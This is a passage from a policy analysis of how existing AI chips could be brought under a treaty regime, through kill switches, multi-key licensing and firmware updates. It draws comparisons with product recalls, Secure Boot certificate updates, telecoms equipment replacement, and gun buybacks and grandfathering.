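China issued the order to reduce its dependence on American technology. The order may not have reduced the number of foreign chips in use, because a data centre that removes its Nvidia GPUs can sell them to a private company. A regime trying to shrink the stock of unrestricted chips would also have to destroy the removed chips or put them somewhere it could monitor.

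### The dispute over kill switches

A power to disable chips after their sale would be dangerous if misused. A government could use it to cripple another country's economy during a dispute. A hacker who gained control of it could shut down thousands of data centres at once, and a mistake by a regulator might do the same. A ruler could turn off the computers of newspapers and opposition parties while leaving the state's own running.

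In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Nvidia said its chips have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and argued that building such features into GPUs would be a bad idea. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because foreign customers who fear American control may turn to Huawei. The objection may still be right, and China's removal order suggests that at least one large buyer takes dependence on foreign chips seriously.

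Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that checking a chip's location doesn't require a kill switch. They are right, since a chip can sign a message about itself without giving anyone the power to stop it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes further, claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the bill's wording is weaker. Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, and the section does not limit the department's other powers. The Act therefore doesn't clearly prevent the department from requiring a kill switch under another law.

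The campaign group, describing an earlier draft, also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. The June text lets the department keep its own record of locations and users. That record is useful for enforcement, but it gives owners worried about surveillance more reason for concern than the campaign page suggests.

Nvidia distinguishes backdoors from software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence is hard to call a backdoor because it is openly documented and the customer installs it. The customer's control also makes such software a weak restriction, though Nvidia partly addressed this in November by announcing that some customers must use the program.

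These replies can't be used to defend Foster's licensing plan, because the plan is meant to stop unlicensed chips from working. A better defence is to divide the power by having several regulators sign each licence, as Petrie suggests. The protection this gives against a shutdown depends on how many signatures a chip requires.

Suppose five governments each hold a signing key. If a chip needs all five signatures, any one government can stop it by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, a single government can license a project that the other four consider dangerous. Requiring three of the five avoids both problems, because it takes three governments to approve a licence and three to block one. A hacker would also have to steal three keys to issue false licences.

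The design of the licence can reduce the danger too. Petrie's scheme has no command that turns a chip off, so a hacker who stole the signing keys could grant more computing time but couldn't cut short time already granted. Longer licences would give a hospital or a bank more time to appeal against a refusal or recover if the licensing office failed, but they would also give a forbidden project more time to finish.

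Splitting the licence keys would not split the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware. New firmware signed with that key could change or remove the licensing rules, or disable a chip if its owner installed it. A treaty body would therefore need to control how Nvidia used the key, perhaps by dividing it between several organisations too. Chips already sold would accept the resulting signatures without changes to their circuits, but foreign owners would have to trust that nobody had kept a complete copy of the original key.

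## What manufacturers' updates and recalls have achieved

Most of the licences and location checks proposed for AI chips have no track record, but companies have often changed or taken back products after selling them. Judging from six such cases, three conditions seem to affect how many owners comply: whether the device needs a service that the maker controls, whether the owner gains by complying, and whether anyone knows who the owners are. Recalls are usually measured by their *completion rate*, the share of recalled or banned items that have been repaired, returned or destroyed.

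### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. The cards were well suited to mining Ethereum, one of the main cryptocurrencies. Nvidia responded by limiting mining on its next card, the RTX 3060. According to the company's announcement, Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver would look for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of chips for professional miners, which were useless for games because they had no display outputs.

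PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that Nvidia told the magazine the new driver would not slow down older cards of the same generation. The journalist had assumed it would. He thought Nvidia's decision was fair because some people had bought those cards for mining, and he suspected that slowing them down after the sale might have had legal consequences.

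Slowing the older cards would have served Nvidia's stated aim, since miners might then have sold them to gamers, but a driver update might not have worked. A miner whose machine runs one program all day can keep the old driver, so the update would have reached few miners. It would have reached many gamers, who weren't the problem, because new games run better with new drivers.

Nvidia had said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the Ethereum mining limit on its GeForce RTX 3060. The limit did not last, partly because Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it on some cards, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. A similar mistake with a firmware licence could be hard to undo, because owners who wanted unrestricted chips could keep the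 faulty version and refuse the next update.

### Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3

Early PlayStation 3 consoles let owners install another operating system, usually Linux, and use the console as an ordinary computer. On 1 April 2010 Sony, citing security concerns, released an update that removed this option from consoles people already owned.

Owners who refused the update could no longer sign in to PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, or play online. They also couldn't run games or Blu-ray films that required the new software. Owners who accepted the update lost Linux and access to any files they kept there. Anyone who wanted both Linux and online games needed a second console.

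The US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, was building a supercomputer out of about 1,700 consoles. It needed them only to run Linux and had no use for PlayStation Network, so it could ignore the update. The cluster went into service later that year. The laboratory had trouble finding spares, because newer models lacked the option to run Linux and consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with the new software. Its supply of suitable machines would therefore shrink as they broke.

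Owners sued, and in 2018 Sony settled a class action for $3.75 million, paying each claimant at most $65. Sony had sold millions of consoles with the feature, so the settlement came to less than a dollar per console. A similar lawsuit would have cost Nvidia little relative to its size, although miners could have claimed lost income, unlike most PlayStation owners, who had only played games.

### New certificates for about a billion PCs

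The closest precedent for a firmware update on AI chips is Microsoft's replacement of the Secure Boot certificates in Windows PCs. Like the check on AI chips, Secure Boot blocks start-up software that lacks an approved signature. The PC checks signatures against certificates stored in its firmware. The original certificates date from 2011, and Microsoft expected them to expire between June and October 2026. Any Windows device made since 2012 might contain them.

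iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns* says the deadline affected virtually every Windows device in the world. There seems to be no official count of the PCs that needed new certificates, but Microsoft's 1.4 billion active Windows devices and sales of about 250 million PCs a year allow a rough estimate. According to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), almost all the devices shipped in 2025 already had the new certificates, as did many of those built in 2024. Subtracting one to two years of sales leaves roughly 0.9 to 1.15 billion PCs.

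Microsoft sent the certificates with its regular monthly updates, so most home users didn't have to do anything. But the process was more delicate than an ordinary update, because a PC had to stage the certificates, write them to its firmware and then start up with new software, restarting after each step (Windows Latest, 2026). Some PCs first needed a firmware update from their own manufacturer. Microsoft released the certificates gradually over nearly two years, checking that each type of PC could take them safely. It extended the release to most supported home PCs only in June 2026.

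Microsoft has not said how many PCs now have the new certificates. Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026), a notice to administrators from late June, says only that "many" individuals and organisations had finished. In February, four months before the deadline, one administrator commented on an event page posted by Heather_Poulsen (2026) that about half of his devices were up to date.

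The number of PCs that normal updates could not reach is easier to estimate. Microsoft no longer supported Windows 10 for free, so PCs running it would get the new certificates only if their owners had enrolled in extended security updates. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Secure Boot replacements could be bad news for Windows 10 users* cites web-traffic data that gave Windows 10 a 36% share in January 2026. If the same share applies to Microsoft's 1.4 billion devices, about 500 million PCs were still running it. They could make up around half of all PCs that needed new certificates, though those enrolled in extended updates would still get them.

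A PC that misses the update keeps working. Microsoft's engineers confirmed that it will still get standard security updates, according to Kundu in *Windows Secure Boot certificates set to expire in June*. However, it will miss new protections for the start-up process, and some new software may eventually fail to load. Microsoft will have more leverage in 2027, when it replaces the certificates for Windows Update itself. PCs without the necessary updates could then stop receiving security fixes, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*.

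The case shows that a company can remotely change the firmware of a very large number of home PCs. The update had many advantages that a licence for AI chips would lack: it was free, arrived automatically and made the PC safer. Owners who learned that an update would limit what their machines could do would have a reason to turn updates off.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7 had one of the highest completion rates of any consumer recall. The phone went on sale in August 2016, and some of the batteries soon caught fire. In mid-September Samsung formally recalled 1 million phones in the United States, where it had received 92 reports of overheating batteries, including 26 of burns (Fortune, 2016). Owners could choose a refund or a replacement. Some of the replacements then caught fire too, and in October Samsung stopped making the phone and recalled every Note 7.

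Samsung and the phone networks gradually made the remaining phones less useful. An update in November stopped the battery from charging beyond 60% and displayed a recall message whenever the owner turned on the screen. SamMobile reported that phones in Europe, South Korea and Australia already had the charging limit and that networks in New Zealand had blocked the phone. In December Samsung announced an update for American phones that would stop them from charging at all.

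| Date | Measures in place | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2016 | Refund or replacement | About 60% in South Korea and the US |
| 7 November 2016 | All phones recalled, 60% charging limit on its way to US phones | About 85% |
| 9 December 2016 | 60% charging limit in the US | Over 93% in the US |
| About five months after the recall began | US phones no longer charge | Over 96% |

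The September figure comes from Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). The later ones come from Weiss's *Samsung* (2016), Samsung itself and PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned*. The figures are not exactly comparable, because many people who handed in a phone in September received another Note 7, which they had to return later. The first row therefore probably overstates early progress.

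Most owners had therefore returned their phones before anyone disabled them. About 7% of American phones had not been returned when the final update came, and if the last two figures in the table cover the same phones, owners returned a little under half of those in about the next two months. It is hard to say how much the update achieved, because these owners may have been responding to the reminders and Samsung's "financial incentives" or simply acting late.

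Return rates for the Galaxy Note 7 differed between countries even with the same charging limit. Farooqui (2016), in *Over 2.7 million Galaxy Note 7 devices returned*, gives rates well above 90% for North America and Europe but a lower one for South Korea. Worldwide, owners had returned 2.7 million of about 3.06 million phones, or 88%, by 12 December.

The carrier Verizon at first refused to send out Samsung's final update, saying that disabling the phones would put people with no other phone at risk, for example in an emergency, according to Fortune (2016). Verizon objected even though it had no financial reason to protect a dangerous phone that Samsung was paying people to return. A company told to disable a customer's working servers would have stronger grounds to object.

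Conditions for Samsung's recall were nearly ideal. The phones were only weeks or months old, the networks could identify most of the buyers, and owners got their money back for something that might burn them. The 96% completion rate was a success for Samsung because each missing phone endangered only a few people, but the same rate might not be enough for a treaty. If 96% of Nvidia's capacity in Epoch AI's count came under control, about 456,000 H100-equivalents would remain outside it, enough for four of the largest training runs if one owner could gather them.

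### Car recalls

American car recalls are a better guide to what happens with older products. Manufacturers must write to owners and repair the fault for free, but federal law does not require owners to bring their cars in. The *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, analyses 3,297 recalls announced between 2010 and 2022. The major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter after repairs became available. This figure excludes cars that manufacturers reported as scrapped, stolen or exported, so most of the other 39% were still around.

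Recall completion rates are much lower for older vehicles. Among recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 84% when the oldest vehicle in the recall was no more than three years old, 63% when it was four to nine, and 34% when it was ten or older. (NHTSA's summary table swaps the last two figures, but its detailed figures by model year show that this must be a labeling error.) Earlier industry figures from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation show the same pattern, with 83% for newer vehicles, 44% for those aged five to ten, and a lower rate for anything older.

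NHTSA suggests that newer cars have higher recall completion rates because their owners already take them to dealers for servicing and warranty repairs, and the dealers know how to reach them. As a car ages, it loses value, changes hands and is taken to dealers less often. Used GPUs change hands in much the same way, but their owners don't have to register them.

Recalls also fix more vehicles when the repair is available sooner. Manufacturers fixed roughly 80% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter when they could offer a repair within 60 days of reporting the fault, but only about 50% when owners had to wait a year or more. NHTSA thinks owners' frustration or apathy may explain some of the gap. An authority that ordered owners to add a security device to their servers before factories could supply it might lose cooperation in the same way.

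The largest American recall involved airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, some of which can explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. Some of the cars were already 20 years old, and there were too few replacement parts. By the fifth quarter of a recall, Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12% of the cars in its Takata recalls, compared with 70% in its other recalls. The gap was much smaller at Honda. Most other manufacturers also repaired a smaller share of cars in Takata recalls, even though the danger was greater than in most recalls.

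NHTSA responded by deciding which cars should get parts first, based on their age and how long they had been exposed to heat and humidity. Together with more outreach and better incentives for owners, this has raised completion rates significantly since 2018. The cars that still had the old airbags had an average model year of 2007. NHTSA's statistics compare every recall at the fifth quarter and don't give a rate for each later year, but the Takata case suggests that a regulator can make progress long after that if it keeps spending money and paying attention.

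### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The US programme to remove Chinese network equipment had the advantage of a small number of known owners. Congress passed a law in 2020 to help telecoms companies remove and replace equipment that it considered a security risk, chiefly from Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, pays their reasonable costs. The recipients are mostly small companies with no more than two million customers each, and the FCC knew who they were because they applied for the money themselves.

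A funding shortfall delayed the programme for years. The companies' approved costs came to $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reports that the FCC could cover only about 39.5% of each company's costs. A law in December 2024 let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it later repaid from a sale of radio spectrum. Most companies then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

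The companies had certified the work as complete for 53 of the 126 main projects (42%) by 15 June, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the other projects had obtained extensions. Only 13 projects had been complete in the FCC's previous report, six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Full funding and a deadline evidently made a big difference, though many of the companies had already been working on their networks for years.

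In their latest reports, 35% of the companies attributed delays to trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months before. About 15% cited a shortage of workers, another 15% cited the weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. The programme was still running in the autumn, since the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026) told companies to send further progress reports by 28 September. Level 3, a larger company whose applications the FCC had first rejected for lack of money, has until May 2027.

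The FCC also proposed fining one recipient $14,000 for keeping inspectors out of two buildings. That company had joined a programme that paid it to comply, so a treaty body should expect more resistance from owners who never wanted to join.

Replacing AI chips would be far more expensive. Epoch counts Nvidia chips equivalent to 11.4 million H100s, and matching their computing power would take about 4.6 million B200s. At $37,000 each, these would cost about $170 billion, excluding servers and installation, or 34 times the approved cost of the FCC's programme. Making them would also use factory capacity that could have supplied new data centres. A working firmware update would avoid nearly all of this expense.

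### The three conditions compared

| Case | Does the device need a service the maker controls? | Does the owner gain by complying? | Does anyone know the owners? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limit | Not for mining | No | Often not | Existing cards left alone |
| PlayStation 3 | Yes for online play, no for Linux | Keeps online play but loses Linux | Only those who sign in | Owners who stayed offline kept Linux |
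| Secure Boot | Only for future updates | Yes, better security | Partly, through Windows Update | Total uptake unpublished |
| Galaxy Note 7 | Yes, networks and updates | Yes, a refund and safety | Mostly | Over 96% in about five months |
| Car recalls | No | Yes, a free repair | Mostly, less so for older cars | 61% after five quarters |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | No | Little, but the government pays | Yes | 42% of projects finished after six years |

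Six cases are too few to separate the effects of the three conditions, especially since the products differ so much. Returning a phone takes a few minutes, while replacing a rural phone network takes years of work on remote towers. The completion rates also come from programmes at different stages. The telecoms companies will probably remove nearly all their Chinese equipment eventually, because the FCC can demand its money back from any that don't, while many old cars will go to the scrapyard unrepaired.

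A benefit to the owner seems to be the weakest of the three. Drivers could get a free repair for a fault that might injure them, yet after more than a year four in ten still hadn't had it done. They may have been busy or thought the danger was small, or the letter may have gone to a previous address. Updates that install automatically avoid this problem until the owner has a reason to block them.

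Controlling a service can give a manufacturer power over owners, but how much depends on what they do with the device. Sony could block online games for anyone who refused its update, but that didn't matter to the Air Force. Samsung had more power because nearly every owner wanted a phone that could charge and make calls. AI work on a machine in the owner's building is closer to the Air Force's use. A downloaded model runs without any contact with Nvidia, so cutting the owner off from Nvidia's services wouldn't stop it.

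An authority that knows who the owners are can pay them, inspect them, take them to court and see which ones haven't finished. The FCC found that knowing the owners doesn't make them act quickly.

### Which AI hardware resembles which case

Chips in the large American cloud companies' data centres most resemble the telecoms equipment, because their owners are few and easy to identify. The cloud companies are better placed than the telecoms owners in one respect, because a firmware licence would let them keep their existing chips. Google and Amazon could change the firmware on the chips they design without asking customers, as Sony could have done if it had owned all the consoles. The cloud companies might want compensation, but with clear rules and a deadline they could well finish updating their chips within a few years.

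Like the Air Force, a university laboratory or a small company that runs its own servers can keep its old firmware and stay offline, though it may have trouble getting repairs. Nvidia could install the new firmware on every GPU that came in for service, as Sony did with its consoles, but this would extend the control slowly. If 4% of GPUs failed each year and every failed one went back to Nvidia, only about a fifth would have the new firmware after six years. Owners who wanted to avoid the new firmware would buy second-hand spares instead.

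People who play new games on Nvidia cards want the latest drivers, and Windows can install these automatically, so a control in the driver could reach many households without any effort on their part. It would work less well on the people it was aimed at, because they could keep an older driver on a separate machine for AI. Nvidia chose to leave existing cards alone in 2021, which suggests that it would resist slowing them down unless the law required it. A ruler could require it and also order internet providers to cut off machines that hadn't installed the update, as New Zealand's phone networks cut off the Note 7, but people could still run models offline.

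Used V100s and other chips that Nvidia no longer supports are like fifteen-year-old cars in that they have probably changed hands, their warranties have expired, and their owners rarely have any contact with the manufacturer. The car recalls suggest that fewer than half of such owners would respond even to an offer that benefited them. Presumably fewer would adopt a voluntary firmware licence, and Nvidia may not be able to produce one for these chips.

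None of the six cases offers much hope for smuggled chips, which meet none of the three conditions. An authority could still make it a crime to keep the chips or offer to buy them at a high price, but people would sell only if they believed that coming forward was safe.

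## Gun buybacks and bans that exempt existing owners

Owners of recalled phones and cars had some reason to comply because the products were faulty. Someone told to give up a working rifle is more like a GPU owner, who has no complaint about the chip and wants to keep using it. Firearms are also the best-studied durable product that governments outlawed after people had bought it. Some governments bought the banned guns back, while others stopped new sales and let existing owners keep what they had. For computing hardware, the useful question is how much of the existing stock these laws reached, rather than whether they reduced violence, which has long been disputed.

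### Three compulsory buybacks

Australia, New Zealand and Canada each banned many semi-automatic guns after a mass shooting and offered to pay owners for them. The schemes were compulsory in that anyone who kept a banned gun without special permission would eventually be breaking the law.

| Country | Collection period | Guns | Estimated stock beforehand | Compensation | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
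| Australia | October 1996 to September 1997 in most states | About 640,000 surrendered | About 1.5 million | A$304 million | A$61 million |
| New Zealand | June to December 2019 | 61,332 surrendered or modified | 54,910 to 240,000 | About NZ$120 million | Up to NZ$35 million |
| Canada | Businesses from November 2024, individuals from January 2026 | 142,866 declared or claimed by June 2026 | About 180,000 | About C$154 million reported so far | C$494 million budgeted |

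In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) describes how Australia's federal and state governments agreed on the ban within two weeks and paid for the buyback with a one-year increase in the national health levy. Officials based their prices on magazine advertisements, importers' price lists and advice from leading gun shops. Owners received an average of about A$475 a gun, and most seem to have thought this fair.

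New Zealand passed its law in April 2019, less than a month after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. The police held 605 public collection events, where a machine press crushed each gun on the spot. Owners could also have an approved gunsmith modify a gun to meet the new rules, the closest firearms equivalent to a retrofit. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) found that the police managed the scheme well, but that running it cost nearly twice the NZ$18 million they first estimated.

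Canada has taken much longer. The government banned more than 1,500 models and variants in May 2020 and has since raised the total to about 2,500, but it did not open its buyback to individual owners until January 2026. When declarations closed on 31 March, 37,869 people had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Late cases raised the number of guns to 68,793 by June. By then, businesses had claimed for another 74,073 guns and received about C$96 million, as Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock* reports from records tabled in Parliament.

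After declaring a gun, the owner still has to book an appointment and hand it over. According to Gunn Reid, in *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, the government told Parliament in November 2026 that it would publish the number collected only when the programme ended. The best public sign of progress may be a disclosure entry reported in Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, which suggests that many individuals have been through the process. Alberta and Saskatchewan are not taking part. In the rest of the country, five provincial and local partners have agreed to take at most 12,836 guns, about a fifth of those declared there. A treaty body would similarly depend on national governments, some of which might not help.

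### Dividing by an unknown number

To calculate a completion rate, an authority has to know how many banned items there were at the start. New Zealand licensed gun owners but kept no record of most individual guns, so the police had to guess. They assumed that the ban covered either 5% or 20% of the country's roughly 759,000 rifles, and 1% or 2% of its 379,000 shotguns. They then added 13,175 military-style guns that they had on record. The lower percentages gave a total of 54,910. The highest estimate, 240,000, came from a separate calculation that took 20% of 1.2 million guns of all types.

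By February 2020, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns. The two estimates give very different completion rates:

61,332 ÷ 54,910 = 112%

61,332 ÷ 240,000 = 26%

The first result is impossible, so the low estimate must have been too low. If the high estimate was right, almost 179,000 banned guns were not collected. The police could report the same collection as a success or a failure, depending on which estimate they used, and the Office of the Auditor-General could not determine whether the scheme had been good value for money.

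Economists who reviewed the estimates for the police thought that confidence would remain low even after significant investment in better research, partly because import records used different categories from the ban. An owner could also turn a legal gun into a banned one by fitting a larger magazine. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar difficulty because it restricts clusters. Sixty-four GPUs on separate desks would be legal, but connecting them would create a covered cluster.

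The police did much better with the guns they had on record. Owners of military-style guns had needed a special endorsement on their licence, and the final count of these guns was 15,037. Owners handed in 67% of them, and by February 2020 another 28% were going through applications for exemption or other official assessments. The police had telephoned these owners. The records probably don't fully explain the better result, though, because owners who had already applied for an endorsement may have been unusually cooperative.

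A register can also produce a misleading completion rate. *Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003), a scholarly study of the Australian buyback, reports that the state of Victoria's register listed about 220,000 guns that became illegal in 1996, and that owners handed in about 210,000. A fifth of the guns handed in had never been registered, so owners handed in only about 168,000 of the registered guns, or 76% rather than the 95% that the raw totals suggest (the study itself says about 70%). An authority that divided chips collected by chips registered could make the same mistake, and the less complete its register was, the more it would overstate its success.

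For Australia as a whole, Reuter and Mouzos give a range of 40% to 80%. Officials had estimated a total of 1.5 million guns by adding up the states' estimates, but several states had no register, and the federal government never set a target. Owners were still coming forward in 2001, when they handed in 5,772 guns and registered 72,000 more during a four-month amnesty in New South Wales.

Canada's estimates of how many banned guns individuals hold are no firmer. The government now puts the number at 166,555, which makes the 68,793 declared about 41% of the total, according to Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared*. CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) reports that officials had set aside money for about 136,000 guns when the programme opened. Using that figure, the share declared would be 51%. The retired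 professor Gary Mauser, in *Ottawa is spending billions to disarm law-abiding Canadians*, an opinion article against the ban, uses estimates of up to 500,000, which would make the share 14%.

The businesses' claims are a reason to doubt the official figure. The government's total of about 180,000 guns leaves only about 13,400 for businesses, which then submitted claims for more than five times as many. Unless the two numbers cover different things, officials badly underestimated the stock of companies that keep invoices and inventories, and they may also have misjudged how many guns people keep at home.

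AI chips are easier to count than guns in one respect, because Epoch AI can estimate sales by model from company accounts and a ban could name the same models. An authority would start with a fair idea of how many chips had been sold, but would be less sure how many still worked. For example, say makers sold a million of one chip six years ago and the authority has collected 500,000. If 4% failed each year, about 783,000 still work and the completion rate is 64%. If 9% failed each year, about 568,000 still work and the rate is 88%. That range is wide, but much narrower than New Zealand's.

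### What the payment achieves

The United States did not compensate owners when it banned bump stocks, which are attachments that use a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The federal firearms agency, the ATF, gave owners until 26 March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in. It estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000. The Washington Times reported that owners had handed in 582 by early April, which is between 0.1% and 0.2% of the estimated number bought.

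True compliance was probably higher, perhaps much higher, because the count left out people who obeyed the rule by cutting up their bump stocks at home. Still, the State of Washington offered $150 per bump stock that spring and took in about 1,000, more than the ATF had received from the whole country. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who won't make a trip to a government office for nothing may make one for $150. A payment also gives the authority a record of what it has collected.

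Payment hasn't been enough in Canada. By the official estimate, the owners of more than half the banned guns in private hands let the deadline for compensation pass. Some may not have known about it, while others object to the ban itself. They also face little immediate pressure, because an amnesty protects them from prosecution. It was due to end in April 2022, but the government has extended it four times. It now lasts until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the 2020 ban, and the government expects that ruling in 2027 (Government of Canada, *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes*, 2026).

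Wilson (2026) told owners in *REMINDER*, a notice from the group that brought the case, that they could "let this date come and go without worry". Narcity's *Ottawa extends amnesty for owners of banned firearms* reports that campaigners for stricter gun laws were unhappy that the government had extended the amnesty before anyone had asked a court for an injunction. The government says owners who missed the deadline have lost their only chance of payment. Owners who believe this and still hold guns have no financial reason to come forward before the amnesty ends, and they have a reason to hope the court strikes down the ban.

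In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the ATF had lacked the power to ban bump stocks. Law-abiding owners had already destroyed theirs, so those who held out ended up better off. A government that ordered people to give up their GPUs would surely face lawsuits too, which would give owners a reason to wait. It could reduce that incentive by storing the chips until the courts had ruled, or by promising to pay owners more if it lost.

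A guaranteed price also brings in items the authority didn't expect to buy. In Australia, one dealer claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts, and the Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. The Australian National Audit Office estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on weapons and parts that the original law did not cover. A buyback that paid a fixed price per GPU would attract dead and obsolete cards, so staff would have to test each card and pay according to its speed. Reuter and Mouzos also point out that when a buyback might be repeated, its price acts as a minimum resale value, which makes buying a gun less risky. If an authority offered $200 for V100s that sell for $60, dealers would import them.

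Paying the market price may not attract the owners an authority most wants to reach. Police in New South Wales gathered data on illegal prices for five types of gun, and for four of them the illegal price was at least four times the legal one. An owner willing to break the law could therefore get much more by selling illegally than by taking the government's offer. The guns Australians handed in were mostly low-risk. In Victoria, nearly half were small-calibre rimfire rifles, and only about one in a thousand was an automatic. A chip buyback might similarly collect mostly old gaming cards, while people with hidden clusters kept their chips.

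Handling costs would also limit which chips were worth buying. Australia spent about A$95 a gun on administration and publicity, and New Zealand up to NZ$570 (roughly US$350). Canada's budget, excluding compensation, comes to nearly C$3,500 for each gun declared or claimed, though the government hasn't said how much of it has been spent. Even at the Australian rate, collecting a used V100 would cost about as much as the chip itself. The cost per chip would be far lower at a data centre, where one team could remove thousands in a visit.

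Some Australian owners spent the buyback money on new guns. Imports of rifles and shotguns rose from about 34,000 in 1995 to 59,000 in 1996, and the Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) mentions anecdotal evidence that people were replacing banned guns with legal ones. A chip buyback would aim for this kind of replacement, with owners handing in unrestricted GPUs and buying ones with operating licences. Vouchers towards a new chip might work better than cash.

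### The guns that the 1994 ban exempted

Letting people keep what they already own is called *grandfathering*. It avoids the cost of a buyback and most of the resistance. The United States tried it in 1994, when Congress banned the manufacture and sale of magazines that held more than ten rounds and of certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features, which the law called assault weapons. Anything made before the law took effect that September stayed legal to own and resell. The exemption covered about 1.5 million guns and tens of millions of magazines, and dealers could keep importing old magazines.

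The criminologist Christopher Koper led the main evaluation for the US Department of Justice, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). In the six cities he studied, the banned guns' share of gun crimes fell by between 17% and 72%. He found no such fall for large magazines, at least through the late 1990s, which he attributed to the immense stock of exempted magazines, enlarged by imports. He thought the law's effects would appear gradually and might not be fully felt for several more years. He also thought any effect on overall gun violence was likely to be small, perhaps too small to measure reliably. The ban expired in September 2004, ten years after it began, with much of the old stock still in use.

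The guns were fairly scarce and had become collectors' items, so many belonged to people who had no intention of committing crimes. The magazines were cheap and plentiful, and old ones fitted new guns. Used GPUs are like the magazines, because an owner can put an old card into a new server. A law that exempted old chips would also need to stop imports of them, or unrestricted chips from other countries would be sold to whoever paid most.

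Even narrow exemptions create loopholes. Queensland at first let owners remove a gun from the register if it was inoperable. Reuter and Mouzos report that two dealers sold a substantial number of guns as inoperable, which buyers then reassembled in other states without a record. A chip register that let owners write off broken GPUs without handing them over would create the same loophole.

### Stockpiling before the deadline

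The 1994 ban increased the stock it was meant to limit. Jeffrey Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, found that prices of the banned guns and magazines rose by more than 50% in 1993 and 1994, while Congress debated the bill. Manufacturers roughly doubled their output of the guns in response. After the ban took effect, prices fell back to earlier levels because manufacturers had made, and speculators had bought, more than people wanted. Buyers could then get an exempted gun at the old price.

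Governments that moved quickly left people less time to buy guns before a ban. Australia's ministers agreed on their ban twelve days after the Port Arthur shooting. New Zealand restricted sales of most of the guns six days after the Christchurch attacks, weeks before Parliament passed the law, and Canada's 2020 ban took effect on the day the government announced it. Australia also paid dealers for their stock at the retail prices of 1 March 1996, before the shooting, so that they could not profit from any later price rise.

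A treaty on AI chips could hardly take buyers by surprise, since governments would have to negotiate it for months or years. At the current growth rate, the unrestricted stock would more than double during a year of debate, even without a rush to beat the ban. Chip makers might not be able to double their output in that time the way gun makers did, because their factories already run near capacity and new ones take years to build. But a rush would probably still change who held the chips, as buyers who expected to need unrestricted ones outbid those who didn't.

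Negotiators could also use a fixed date, by announcing at the start of the talks that the rules would cover every chip sold after that day. Buyers would then gain nothing by rushing to buy. The announcement would have to be credible, and a country that expected the talks to fail might stockpile chips anyway.

### Why chips are not like rifles

A well-kept rifle can work as well as a new one for decades, so it holds its value. Chips wear out sooner and, as the price of used V100s shows, lose value to better models. This makes a late buyback of chips much cheaper than an early one. It also gives chip owners a reason to sell early that Canada's gun owners don't have, because someone who refuses $1,900 for an A100 today can expect a lower offer next year, provided the authority keeps to market prices. An authority could publish a schedule of falling payments in advance, though the payments would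 have to fall faster than the market price to encourage people to sell at once. If scarcity made unrestricted chips more valuable, as it briefly did with guns in 1994, owners would again gain by waiting.

Using a chip also leaves more traces than hiding a rifle. A gun can stay hidden for twenty years and still work, but a cluster of old GPUs is useful only while it runs, and its electricity use may then reveal it. An authority that missed the cluster in a buyback would have further chances to find it, although a single card in a gaming PC would be no easier to notice than a rifle.

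Every gun left over after a buyback matters because it is fully usable by itself. The greatest difference with chips is that a single hidden one cannot train a large model. If an authority bought back 80% of ten million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, the remaining two million would have the nominal capacity of 200,000 H100s. But home internet connections are too slow to combine them for a large training run, so a treaty body could reasonably leave them alone. It would worry far more about one owner with 10,000 H100s, who would have only a twentieth of that capacity but could use it all at once.

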